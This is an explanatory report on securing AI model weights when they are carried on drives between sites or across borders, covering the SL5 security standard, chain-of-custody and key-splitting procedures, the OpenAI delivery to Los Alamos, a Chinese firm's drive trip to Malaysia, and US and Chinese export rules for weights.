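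The work began as a task force at a US think tank. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, about 50 people from AI labs, data-centre operators, chip makers and national security take part, and current best practice at AI developers does not reach Level 5. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated in a talk (*Security*, 2025) that most leading labs were somewhere between finishing Level 2 and reaching Level 3, and said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights. These were her own impressions from dealing with the companies, which do not publish their levels.

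Under the standard, all work on protected models takes place in Red Zones. These are hardened areas with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, and shielding against radio leaks. They allow no wireless devices, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The computers inside form a network that can connect only to Red Zones at other sites, over encrypted links.

Within that network, the weights stay in *weight enclaves*. A weight enclave is an isolated section that contains the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights, whether to train them, run them or study how they work. The main rules are:

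- Each enclave must be in a single physical facility.
- Hardware must limit how fast data can leave it.
- No direct network link may join two enclaves.
- Any transfer too large for the outgoing limit must go on encrypted physical media.
- Only tested and signed software may run inside, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.
- Operations on weights need the approval of two people, including a custodian with the highest clearance.

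The draft says each developer should set its own limit, based on the size of the model and the attackers it expects. The task force lists the choice of suitable thresholds among its open questions. The approach assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave, and the draft calls for other controls where it isn't.

A developer can keep the outputs small by removing a model's written reasoning before sending the answer, or by combining many results into one. It can also have the protected model send out only the plan for an experiment, which less capable models then carry out elsewhere on the network. Incoming data does not count against the limit, so the limit is no reason to send the 80 TB dataset by courier, but data from outside has to wait in a separate staging area for screening.

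### The drive as the approved route

Many security policies treat portable drives as a leak risk, as with the EU Code's alert for copies to unmanaged devices. Under the SL5 Standard, however, a drive is the approved way to move a model between enclaves.

If an enclave limits its network to 100 kB/s, its security depends on the custody of drives. The enclave also needs a port where staff can write a model to a drive, perhaps at 2 GB/s, which is 20,000 times faster than the network. A model that would take a thief 231 days to steal over the network would take 17 minutes to copy at the port. The thief would first have to get into a guarded room, which is much harder than attacking from abroad, but the network limit does not protect a model once it is on a drive.

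A developer that lifts the network limit for a few hours for each approved transfer must give some person or program the power to lift it, and attackers would try to steal that power. A limit fixed in hardware avoids this risk because nobody can lift it.

Carrying a drive also makes record-keeping easier, because the older custody rules work well for physical objects. Staff can count drives, seal them, sign for them and notice when one is late.

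At least one leading developer has delivered weights by hand. According to a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases contained the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, for installation on a supercomputer called Venado. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network. Researchers at the US nuclear security laboratories share the machine.

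Los Alamos needed one delivery of a finished model, but an AI developer changes its models constantly, and its staff expect to work on them from wherever they live. Thiergart said that getting leading engineers to move to the desert to be near the data centres would be extremely hard, and that the strict compartments typical of secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. She also listed as an open problem whether a developer could still serve a model to users at Level 5. The task force doesn't yet know how much an air gap would slow researchers down. MATS, a research training programme, lists measuring this slowdown among the projects for new researchers on its recruitment page *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, along with work on a prototype SL5 data centre.

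### Long distances and training across sites

One of the draft's two doubts about its own design is whether anyone can secure a long-distance link well enough. Any enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone has to run through hardened conduit with alarms, even if it is encrypted. A developer can build that between neighbouring buildings, but building hundreds of kilometres of it would be much harder.

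The other doubt concerns training runs spread over several sites, which developers may want because one site may not have enough power or chips. The sites have to keep exchanging model updates, and enclaves at different sites would have to do so with carried media.

This would be awkward for the example model, which trains for 100,000 steps over 90 days, or one step every 78 seconds. If two sites three hours apart exchange 2 TB drives, each exchange takes 3.6 hours, as in the table. The sites could therefore exchange results only about once every 165 steps, and the training method would have to tolerate that. The whole run would require about 600 exchanges and 1,200 drive journeys, each with its own handovers and chance of loss.

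*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers similar delays as a way for countries to stop each other from secretly linking groups of chips for training. It suggests that a 10-hour transfer might be slow enough to deter a developer, whereas a limit that let a thief take the weights in 10 hours would clearly be too loose. A network limit strict enough to prevent theft will therefore also prevent ordinary training across sites, and couriers would only partly make up for it.

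### Making a lost drive matter less

Some proposals would make carried weights useless to anyone who stole them. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports on the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE, which is meant to let weights run only on approved hardware. The public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so OPAQUE has yet to show that the lock works on actual hardware.

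*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes developing a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing with them. Other machines could send it queries and receive answers but could not read the weights. A developer could then carry the module itself between sites, and a thief would have to break into the hardware to get a copy. No such device exists yet for a large model.

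For now, the protection of a drive in transit depends on encryption and the people carrying it. The SL5 Standard covers building security in detail, including how many minutes guards have to respond to an alarm. For carried media, version 0.1 calls only for encryption and "appropriate physical safeguards". It does not specify how many couriers should travel, how they should seal the drive, who should hold the key or what should happen if the drive is late. MATS lists the next version and implementation guidance as future work, so a developer that adopts the current draft has to write its own transport procedure.

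## Carrying a drive from one site to another

A developer writing its own transport procedure can start from the rules of US government agencies, which have long carried secrets on tapes and disks. These rules set out what a procedure has to achieve but leave most of the practical choices open. To see what those choices involve, suppose the developer of the example model wants to move the drive in Safe 3 from Site A to Site B, three hours away by car.

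### What the US control requires

The main rule is MP-5, the control on media transport in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Open Security Architecture's *MP-05 Media Transport* reproduces its text. An organisation that takes storage media outside its controlled areas, meaning the spaces it protects with its own safeguards, must:

- protect and control the media, by means it chooses;
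- stay accountable for them;
- document what it does to transport them;
- allow only authorised people to take part.

The guidance gives encryption and locked containers as examples of protection. It allows outside couriers and calls for tracking or records along the way, so that the organisation can prevent and detect loss, destruction or tampering.

Protection and accountability are separate duties here, so encrypting a drive and putting it in the ordinary post is not enough.

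MP-5(3), an optional addition to the basic control, requires an identified custodian for the whole journey. NIST's discussion, copied in *MP-5 Media Transport*, allows custody to pass from one person to another as long as the custodian is always clear. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires MP-5 for two classes of service, but its *Media Protection* page does not fill in the blanks that NIST left and lists no class for which the named custodian is compulsory. A company could probably satisfy the basic control with a parcel service, a tracking number and a spreadsheet, but the optional custodian is well worth having for a drive whose contents may have cost a hundred million dollars to produce.

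### Before the drive leaves

Two people should approve the journey, even if others have already approved making the copy. Their approval should cover one drive, identified by serial number, and state where it is going, who will carry it, when it is due and what will happen to it afterwards. Without the serial number, an insider could use a genuine approval to walk out with a second drive. A standing approval for "transfers to Site B" is worse, because nobody decides whether each journey should go ahead. The approvers should also ask how much of the model Site B needs. A team that only wants to run the model needs the 2 TB of weights, not the 14 TB checkpoint, from which a thief could resume training.

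Next, an engineer hashes the 400 files, signs the manifest, packs everything into an encrypted container and writes the container to the drive. The engineer must encrypt the files before writing them, because flash drives often keep old data in spare blocks that ordinary commands cannot reach, and unencrypted copies may remain there. The engineer then reads the container back from the drive and hashes it, which takes 17 minutes. Without this check, nobody could tell from a hash mismatch at Site B whether the data was damaged on the road or before the car left.

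One layer of encryption may not be enough for weights that a foreign state wants. For network links between sites, *Security Architecture*, part of the SL5 Standard, calls for two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, following a "Rule of Two" from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's rules for stored classified data also rely on two layers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the contents. A developer can apply two layers to a drive by putting an encrypted container on a self-encrypting drive. This adds a second key to protect, which has to be kept apart from the first for the extra layer to help.

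The label needs only a serial number and the telephone number of a security desk, which let an honest finder return the drive without helping a thief. A thief who read "Frontier weights, Site B" would learn that the drive is valuable and where the other copy is kept. The drive should still have a label, because a colleague may mistake an unlabelled drive for a spare and wipe it.

Marta Dolan, the drive's custodian at Site A, then locks it in a case and closes the case with a numbered seal that breaks on opening. The seal helps the recipient notice if someone has opened the case, though it does not keep anyone out. It works only if the recipient knows which number to expect, because a thief can cut off one seal and fit another of the same make. Dolan should therefore send the number to Site B by message, not on a form inside the case.

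Before sealing the case, the person responsible for sealing it notes the readings on the drive's internal counters. Many solid-state drives record how many times they have powered on and the total data read from them. An unexplained increase between departure and arrival would suggest that someone copied the data.

### On the road

Two people should carry the case, so that one can stay with it while the other pays for fuel, and so that a thief has to bribe or overpower both. However, each may assume the other is watching and leave the case unattended. Making one the custodian and the other a witness helps prevent this, and also makes it clear who has custody, as NIST asks. Changing the pairs from trip to trip makes collusion harder.

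An outside courier is cheaper, but a parcel company typically scans a package only as it enters and leaves each depot. Its record therefore has gaps of hours, during which the drive is in vans and warehouses among strangers. Armed guards deter robbers but also show that the case is valuable, so they make most sense when the likely attackers already know about the delivery. If few people know of the trip, two employees in an ordinary car may be safer.

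The carriers check in every 20 minutes, and a tracker in the case reports its position, so Site A can raise the alarm before the drive is due. Neither measure shows whether the case has been opened, and a passenger with a laptop could copy the whole container in 17 minutes, between check-ins.

The developer also has to decide when a drive counts as having left its carriers' control, and what to do if it is recovered. The NSA's data-at-rest package of March 2026, which sets requirements for protecting stored classified data with commercial products, has rules on continuous physical control and on devices that are lost and then recovered. A developer should settle both points before the first journey, because after an incident everyone involved will have a reason to choose a lenient answer. A strict definition would count the case as under control only while a carrier can see and reach it,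 which would rule out leaving it in a hotel safe or the boot of a parked car. The safest rule is never to reuse a recovered drive, however soon it reappears, because whoever had it may have altered its internal software.

### On arrival

Jonas Weber, the receiving custodian at Site B, checks the seal against the number Dolan sent him before he signs for the case. The carrier signs the same record, with the time. If Weber signs before checking the seal and it turns out to be broken, nobody can tell who had the case when it broke. Leaving the case at the reception desk is no better, because the receptionist then has custody of a frontier model without anyone's approval.

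Weber shouldn't plug the drive into the training cluster, because an unfamiliar drive can attack the machine it connects to. Every USB drive contains a small processor that identifies the device to the computer, and an attacker can reprogram some of these processors so that the drive poses as a keyboard and types commands. Instead, Weber checks the serial number, the counters and the container's hash on a machine with no network connection. None of these checks requires the key.

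If all three are right, Weber asks for the key, opens the container on the isolated machine, checks the signature on the manifest and hashes the 400 files. An ordinary virus scan adds little, because a scanner can't tell 2 TB of learned numbers from random data. The manifest is a stricter test, because Weber can reject any file that is not listed or whose hash does not match. Site B should also refuse file formats that can hold program code as well as numbers, because some of them run that code when a computer loads the model.

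Staff should update the register at every handover and list the drive as "in transit", with a due time, while it is being carried. If the register still shows the drive in Safe 3, nobody will look for it when it fails to arrive. Loading the model at Site B creates another copy, which needs its own entry. The developer then has at least three copies: the original at Site A, the one on the drive and the new one at Site B.

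Someone then has to decide what happens to the drive, or it will probably end up in a drawer. Site B can erase it, which removes a copy that somebody could steal, or lock it away as a backup with Weber as custodian.

### Who holds the key

The drive's encryption key has to travel by a separate route, and the carriers should never hold it, because a thief who took both the key and the drive would have the model.

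An authenticator is anything that proves a person's right to get in, such as a password or a hardware token. NIST's catalogue calls for protecting it in proportion to the information it unlocks, so the passphrase for the example model's container deserves as much protection as the model. NIST also expects people to keep possession of their authenticators, not to share them, and to report a lost one immediately.

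Keys are much easier to steal than weights. The example model's weights would take 231 days to leave an enclave with a 100 kB/s limit, while a 256-bit key, which is 32 bytes long, would take about a third of a millisecond. The limit that makes the developer carry its models on drives therefore doesn't protect the keys to those drives. A capable attacker could steal the key over the network from anywhere in the world and have someone copy the encrypted drive in transit.

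Splitting the key reduces this risk. Cutting it in two and giving each person half is a crude way to do this, because it leaves each person less to guess. Someone with half of a twelve-character password has only six characters to find, which a computer can often do quickly.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir devised a better way in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 42 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The developer picks a secret random number, say 17, and gives person number *x* the share

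share = key + 17 × *x*

keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number, here 101. The three shares are 59, 76 and 93. They lie on a straight line, and the key is the point where the line crosses zero. Persons 1 and 3 can work out the slope, (93 − 59) ÷ 2 = 17, and then the key, 59 − 17 = 42. Person 1 alone knows one point, and a line can pass through that point from any starting value between 0 and 100, so the share gives no information about the key. Real systems do the same with numbers about 77 digits long.

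For this journey, one share could go to a security officer at Site A, one to Weber and one to an officer at headquarters. Weber cannot open the drive alone, even with a carrier's help, but the drive can still be opened if one share is lost. The officer at Site A should release a share only after confirming the seal number and the container hash with Weber over a second channel, such as a call to a number already on file. NIST describes this use of a separate channel to verify a request as out-of-band authentication. An attacker who controls Site B's email could not obtain the share through email alone.

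The key is vulnerable when its shares are combined, because the machine that decrypts the container must hold the complete key for a while, and anyone who controls that machine can take the key. This is another reason to open the container on an isolated machine. Once Site B has loaded the weights and protected them with its own key, the developer should destroy every copy of the transport key, so that any copy of the container made in transit stays unreadable.

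Alternatively, the sites can use public-key encryption. Site B creates a pair of keys inside a secure chip, and Site A uses the public one to encrypt the container's key. Only the chip can decrypt it, so the encrypted key can safely travel with the drive. However, Site A must be certain that the public key is Site B's, and the encryption method must remain unbroken for as long as the weights need protection.

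These arrangements make the loss of a drive much less serious only if the developer can account for the key. If a drive disappears, investigators will ask who held each share of the key, which machines have ever held the whole key, and whether the engineer who created it kept a copy. The developer therefore needs a log for the key as well as one for the drive. Without a key log, the developer should assume that whoever has the drive can read the weights.

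### A journey with a 40-minute gap

Here is an invented log of the drive's journey on 3 December 2026. Priya Nair is the custodian in transit, and Owen Blake is the driver and witness.

| Time | Event | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 08:05 | Dolan takes drive PX-204417 out of Safe 3 | Safe's electronic log |
| 08:10–08:27 | Dolan hashes the container: 41d0…8ea3, a match | Program output |
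| 08:30 | Dolan notes the counters: 5 power-ons, 4.0 TB read | Photograph |
| 08:40 | Dolan closes the case with seal 58213 | Photograph |
| 08:50 | Dolan hands the case to Nair; Blake witnesses | Site A camera |
| 09:00 | The car leaves Site A | Gate camera |
| 09:20–10:20 | Nair checks in every 20 minutes | Tracker positions |
| 10:20–11:00 | No check-in | None: the tracker is silent |
| 11:00–11:40 | Nair checks in every 20 minutes | Tracker positions |
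| 12:00 | The car reaches Site B on time | Gate camera |
| 12:10 | Nair hands the case to Weber; seal 58213 is intact | Site B camera |
| 12:20 | Weber notes the counters: 6 power-ons, 4.0 TB read | Photograph |
| 12:22–12:39 | Weber hashes the container: 41d0…8ea3, a match | Program output |

Neither carrier can explain the 40-minute silence. Nair was the custodian throughout, so the developer knows who has to answer for it. But the developer has only the carriers' word for where the case was during that time, so the silence is an accountability gap.

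At 2 GB a second, a computer could read 4.8 TB during the 40-minute gap, more than twice the size of the container. Copying the container would leave 23 minutes to open and close the case. If the drives had held the 14 TB checkpoint, a thief reading them one at a time would have copied about a third of it. The ordinary intervals between check-ins were also long enough to copy the weights, but the tracker shows that the case was on the road to Site B then. During the gap, it could have been in another vehicle, with specialists and better equipment.

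The matching hash in the log shows that the container is unaltered. The intact seal is evidence that nobody opened the case, though a skilled attacker can defeat many seals. The counters are evidence against ordinary copying, because Weber's connection accounts for the one additional power-on and reading the container would have raised the total read from 4.0 to 6.0 TB. Someone who read the memory chips directly or altered the drive's software might have left the counters unchanged. The car arrived on time, which makes a long stop less likely, but Nair could have copied the drive while Blake drove.

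Investigators can check how long other cars lose their signal on that stretch of road. If they regularly lose it for four minutes, poor reception does not explain a forty-minute gap. Anything the carriers remember later should go into a new log entry marked with the time it was written. If the log is a hash chain and its latest hash has been deposited outside the company, nobody can insert a 10:40 check-in without detection.

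All this makes copying unlikely but does not rule it out. The developer does not need to find out whether it happened, because nobody has released the key yet. Site A can destroy all three key shares, encrypt the weights again under a new key and send another drive, which takes about another four hours, including the journey. Any copy of the first container would then be useless, unless someone had already stolen its key. If the key had gone in the car, the developer would have to treat the example model as possibly stolen because of one missed check-in.

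### The Los Alamos delivery

The public knows the outline of one hand delivery of a leading developer's weights, from OpenAI to Los Alamos National Laboratory. In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or another o-series reasoning model on the Venado supercomputer. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share the supercomputer. Los Alamos announced that Venado would move to a secure, classified network.

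The journalist Joshua Keating (2026) reports in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that o3's weights arrived in May 2025 in locked briefcases under armed guard. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, which made carrying the model the natural choice. Keating visited the laboratory in January 2026, so he did not see the delivery himself. In its August 2025 statement, the laboratory confirmed that o3 was running on Venado but did not say how it got there.

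Guards and locked cases count as protection under MP-5. The public accounts omit whether OpenAI encrypted the weights, who held the key, who signed for the cases, whether the drives left again, and why there was more than one briefcase. The cases may have held spare copies, parts of the model that were useless on their own, or bulky drives.

The exact date the weights entered the classified network is also unclear. According to Vox, scientists first used the model for a wide range of research, and Venado moved to the secure network in August so that they could use it for weapons work. The move cut off a number of other research projects. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory said only that the move had happened "earlier this year". A nearly identical statement from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the weapons laboratories, mentions only "o-series"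 models and does not identify the model as o3 (NNSA, 2025).

If Vox has the order of events right, o3's weights entered a classified system without being physically moved. The transfer changed who could access them and which rules applied, but no drive was handed over, so there was no obvious point at which to sign for them. A developer in this position should record a change of network as it would a change of custodian.

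Scientists at the three laboratories now use the model from their desktop computers, and OpenAI committed to reviewing uses selectively and having researchers with security clearances consult on safety. None of the public statements identifies who is now responsible for the weights, or whether OpenAI can inspect the machine or count the copies on it. They also don't address whether the laboratory may put the model on backup tapes or other computers, or whether it must eventually return or erase the model.

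Supercomputers at Los Alamos now last about three to five years on average, according to Keating. Venado dates from 2024, so it may be retired between 2027 and 2029, and someone will then have to deal with whatever is on its disks. The laboratory is used to looking after physical media, and keeps some nuclear data on tapes because the data are too sensitive for an accessible network. Drives went missing there in 2000, which is a good reason to keep careful records. OpenAI and the laboratory may have a written agreement covering all of this, but a nuclear weapons laboratory has obvious reasons not to publish one.

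## Taking a drive or laptop across a border

The procedure for a three-hour car journey also works for a flight abroad, but customs officers can take the case from its carrier, and the journey may need a government's permission. Export laws developed mainly for goods and technical know-how, and they don't fit trained models well. The United States added model weights to its export controls in 2025 and removed them in 2026.

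### Sixty hard drives to Malaysia

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how four engineers from a Chinese AI developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives of the company's data in a suitcase. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data onto the servers to train a model and later flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

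The company had planned the trip for months, and its staff spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and the training program because major changes would be hard once the data was abroad. They chose drives because they expected an internet transfer to take months.

The company had used the same data centre since July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began auditing customers more strictly, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead, so it registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. On an earlier trip the engineers had packed all the drives in one piece of luggage, but in March they spread them over four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs.

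Many later accounts give the volume of data as 4.8 petabytes (4,800 TB). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, for example, takes 80 TB as the content of each drive. The original report has only "The drives contained 80 terabytes", which could have three meanings:

| What the 80 TB refers to | On each drive | In total | Time to send at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
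| All 60 drives | 1.3 TB | 80 TB | 7.4 days |
| Each suitcase | 5.3 TB | 320 TB | 30 days |
| Each drive | 80 TB | 4,800 TB | 1.2 years |

The first reading is the natural one. The last is almost certainly wrong, because the largest hard drives on sale in early 2025 held 36 TB. The engineers' estimate that an internet transfer would take months is consistent with a total of 80 TB, which would take 74 days at 100 megabits a second, a plausible speed for a connection out of China.

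The engineers needed to carry far less on the trip home, since several hundred gigabytes fit on one pocket drive. Huang and Lin do not report whether the engineers encrypted any of the drives, what happened to the 60 drives afterwards, or whether anyone erased the copies on the rented servers. The data centre may still have had the dataset and the finished model after the engineers left.

### Malaysia's inquiry

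Malaysia's trade ministry responded on 18 June 2025 that it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, the national news agency Bernama reported. Servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the country's Strategic Trade Act. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), the ministry added that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions, but that circumventing export controls was illegal. China's foreign ministry replied that it requires Chinese firms to follow local law and opposes pressure on other countries to limit cooperation with China.

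On 14 July the ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance US AI chips from Malaysia or move them through it. The requirement came under a catch-all clause, which requires 30 days' notice for unlisted items that someone suspects may be misused (The Star, *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*, 2025). The permit would not have affected the engineers, because they brought in data and took out a model without moving any chips.

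The trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, said that month that investigators had found no evidence but were still looking, Bernama reported. Free Malaysia Today's *No evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025) shows that he meant evidence of chip smuggling. The ministry does not appear to have announced any finding about the carried drives.

### Why the chip controls did not plainly apply

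US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but this company rented chips already in Malaysia. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, concludes that US rules therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers to whom the chips could not be exported.

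The data was not an American product, so US export law gave no obvious grounds for stopping it at either airport. The finished model was harder to classify. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, put certain model weights under control. Among its provisions, reproduced in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, was a warning sign for companies that rent out computing power: a customer with a foreign headquarters who wants to train a model large enough to be controlled. But companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and the model was probably too small anyway. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. If each of the 300 servers had eight Nvidia H100 chips, and each chip managed about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, then:

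10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (300 × 8 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about 3.3 years

The US government closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5", which includes China). A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after receiving the chips.

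Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Assuming, as before, that the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s each, they would have scored about 38 million, more than three times the limit. The Malaysian shell company would not have avoided the rule, which depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. The data centre would have struggled to claim ignorance, because it had suggested the shell company.

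Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS makes contestable claims in the new rule about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, so the legal status of the March 2025 trip is still open to argument. The new rule controls chips and their use, and a traveller can still carry a dataset to Malaysia and bring a model back without breaking the rule.

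### What counts as an export

Export rules matter more directly to an American developer that sends its own weights abroad. The US Export Administration Regulations cover most civilian and dual-use items, and it takes several steps to work out what they require for a particular journey.

An *export* is any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. Taking an item abroad counts even if the traveller owns it, intends to bring it back or never shows it to anyone. Posting a drive to London, carrying it there in luggage and sending its contents there over the internet are all exports unless a specific rule excludes them.

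A *deemed export* happens inside the United States. If someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Permanent US residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose. Showing the technology on a screen or explaining it aloud can be a release, so a deemed export may not appear in a register of copies.

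Most exports don't need a licence. That depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. If a licence is necessary, one of the regulations' licence exceptions may allow the export without one. Two exceptions are written with travellers in mind:

- **Temporary exports (TMP)** cover the tools of a traveller's trade, such as an employer's laptop. The traveller must keep them under effective control and normally bring them back within a year. Technology may go too, if the traveller takes precautions against unauthorised access, such as passwords and secure connections, and if only people already entitled to it can use it.
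- **Baggage (BAG)** covers belongings that travellers own themselves and need for their own use or work. An employee can't use it for a company's drive.

Both exceptions exclude some items and destinations. For TMP, "effective control" includes leaving the item in a hotel safe, which is too loose a standard for frontier weights.

### The rule on encrypted data

For an encrypted drive, a traveller may not need an exception at all. BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, section 734.18 of the regulations, excludes "sending, taking, or storing" technology or software if it meets four conditions:

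1. It is unclassified.
2. It has end-to-end encryption. Nobody may decrypt it between the sender and the intended recipient, and no third party may have the means to do so.
3. The encryption meets a US government standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successors, with key management that follows NIST's guidance. Other equally effective methods are acceptable.
4. Nobody intentionally stores it in a D:5 country.

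The exclusion covers data on a carried drive because its wording includes "taking". The sender and recipient may be the same person, so an engineer can encrypt files at home and open them in a hotel abroad. A foreign national may carry the drive, because being able to access the data in encrypted form does not count as a release. The exclusion applies only to the data, so taking the drive itself abroad is still an export, though an ordinary drive rarely needs a licence.

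The second condition allows for a "security boundary" within each country. Site A can handle the weights unencrypted on its own network before packing them into the encrypted container, and the receiving site can do the same after opening it. But a company may not decrypt the container at a hub in a third country and encrypt it again for the next leg. The condition also affects who may hold the shares of a split key. Three employees of the developer are probably safe. If any two shares can open the container and the developer leaves two with an outside key-storage firm, a third party has the means of decryption and the exclusion no longer applies.

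Sending the key can also require a licence. Under a companion rule, section 734.19, anyone who sends a key or password knowing that it will release controlled technology needs the same permission as they would to send the technology itself. For the example model, the security officer at Site A releases one share of the key by telephone after the drive arrives. If the drive has gone abroad, that call makes the weights readable there, so the officer should check beforehand whether the export is permitted and log the call as part of it.

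The fourth condition is the least clear for a traveller. Under a note to it, data in transit over the internet does not count as stored, so an encrypted file can pass through a server in a D:5 country on its way to Japan without breaking the condition. The note does not mention drives. Suppose a courier changes planes in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. The drive is arguably only passing through, since nobody intends to store anything there, but the omission of carried drives from the note could also be deliberate. A weekend in a hotel safe looks more like storage than a two-hour layover does. A developer can avoid the question by booking a route that avoids D:5 countries, or it can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

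### Control of the weights themselves

Whether a licence is needed depends on how the regulations classify weights, which was unusually hard to determine between January 2025 and November 2026.

The AI Diffusion Rule created a category for certain model weights, 4E091, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A common estimate of training operations is:

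6 × parameters used for each token × number of training tokens

If the example model used all trillion parameters for every token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, the result would be 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, just over the threshold. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. With 50 billion in use, the result would be 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, far below the threshold. Both models would take up 2 TB, so a customs officer could not have told from the file size whether a model needed a licence.

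The E in the code marks the category as technology rather than software. Deemed exports include technology but not compiled software, so by classifying weights as technology, BIS brought them under rules about foreign staff as well as foreign destinations.

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule in practice. Just before the May 2025 compliance date, Jeffery Kessler, the Trump administration's head of export controls, told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Commerce Department announced this in a press release, but the web version "announced" that the department was rescinding the rule, while the PDF version only "initiated" the rescission. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a new rule for review that would have rescinded parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. It withdrew the new rule two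 weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release was a rule. Federal agencies must send new rules to Congress before they can take effect, and the department had not sent the release. It argued that the release was only a first step towards a decision. GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May 2026. It found that the department had not finished rescinding the Diffusion Rule, but that the order not to enforce it was final, applied to everyone and changed what companies had to do. The order was therefore a rule, and the department should have submitted it to Congress.

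GAO also confirmed that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies had no legally valid exemption and had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. A developer that flew covered weights to an office abroad without a licence that summer would have been relying on a press release to do something the regulation still prohibited.

The rule of 19 November 2026 ended this by formally rescinding most of the Diffusion Rule, including category 4E091. BIS noted that nobody had ever enforced it. Weights that fit no other category are now "EAR99", the label for items that are subject to the regulations but not on the control list. They can go to most countries without a licence. Restrictions still apply to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, people and companies on US blacklists, and uses such as weapons of mass destruction. A model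 trained on controlled technical data, such as missile designs, may fall into the category for that data. The regulations don't cover weights that anyone can download.

### An 18-day order covering foreign staff

In June 2026, while 4E091 was still in the regulations but unenforced, a directive restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The restrictions extended to foreign staff and lasted 18 days.

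An order like this is hard to follow without good custody records. On the first day, the developer has to find every foreign national who can reach any copy of the named models. That includes engineers with access to the training cluster, the custodian of a safe, and anyone carrying a drive. The register entry for the example model in Safe 3 gives Marta Dolan's name but not her citizenship, so the security team would have to match the register against personnel files. Those files need careful handling, because US law forbids many employers from discriminating by citizenship.

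If Dolan were a foreign citizen, she would have to hand the drive to someone else and record the handover, then perhaps take it back less than three weeks later. A drive on its way to a foreign office would be a harder case, because the carrier might no longer be allowed to keep it and the office might not be allowed to receive it. The developer should decide in advance who can take over at short notice and keep enough US custodians at each site to do so.

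### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but it doesn't cover giving foreigners access to the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and future open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

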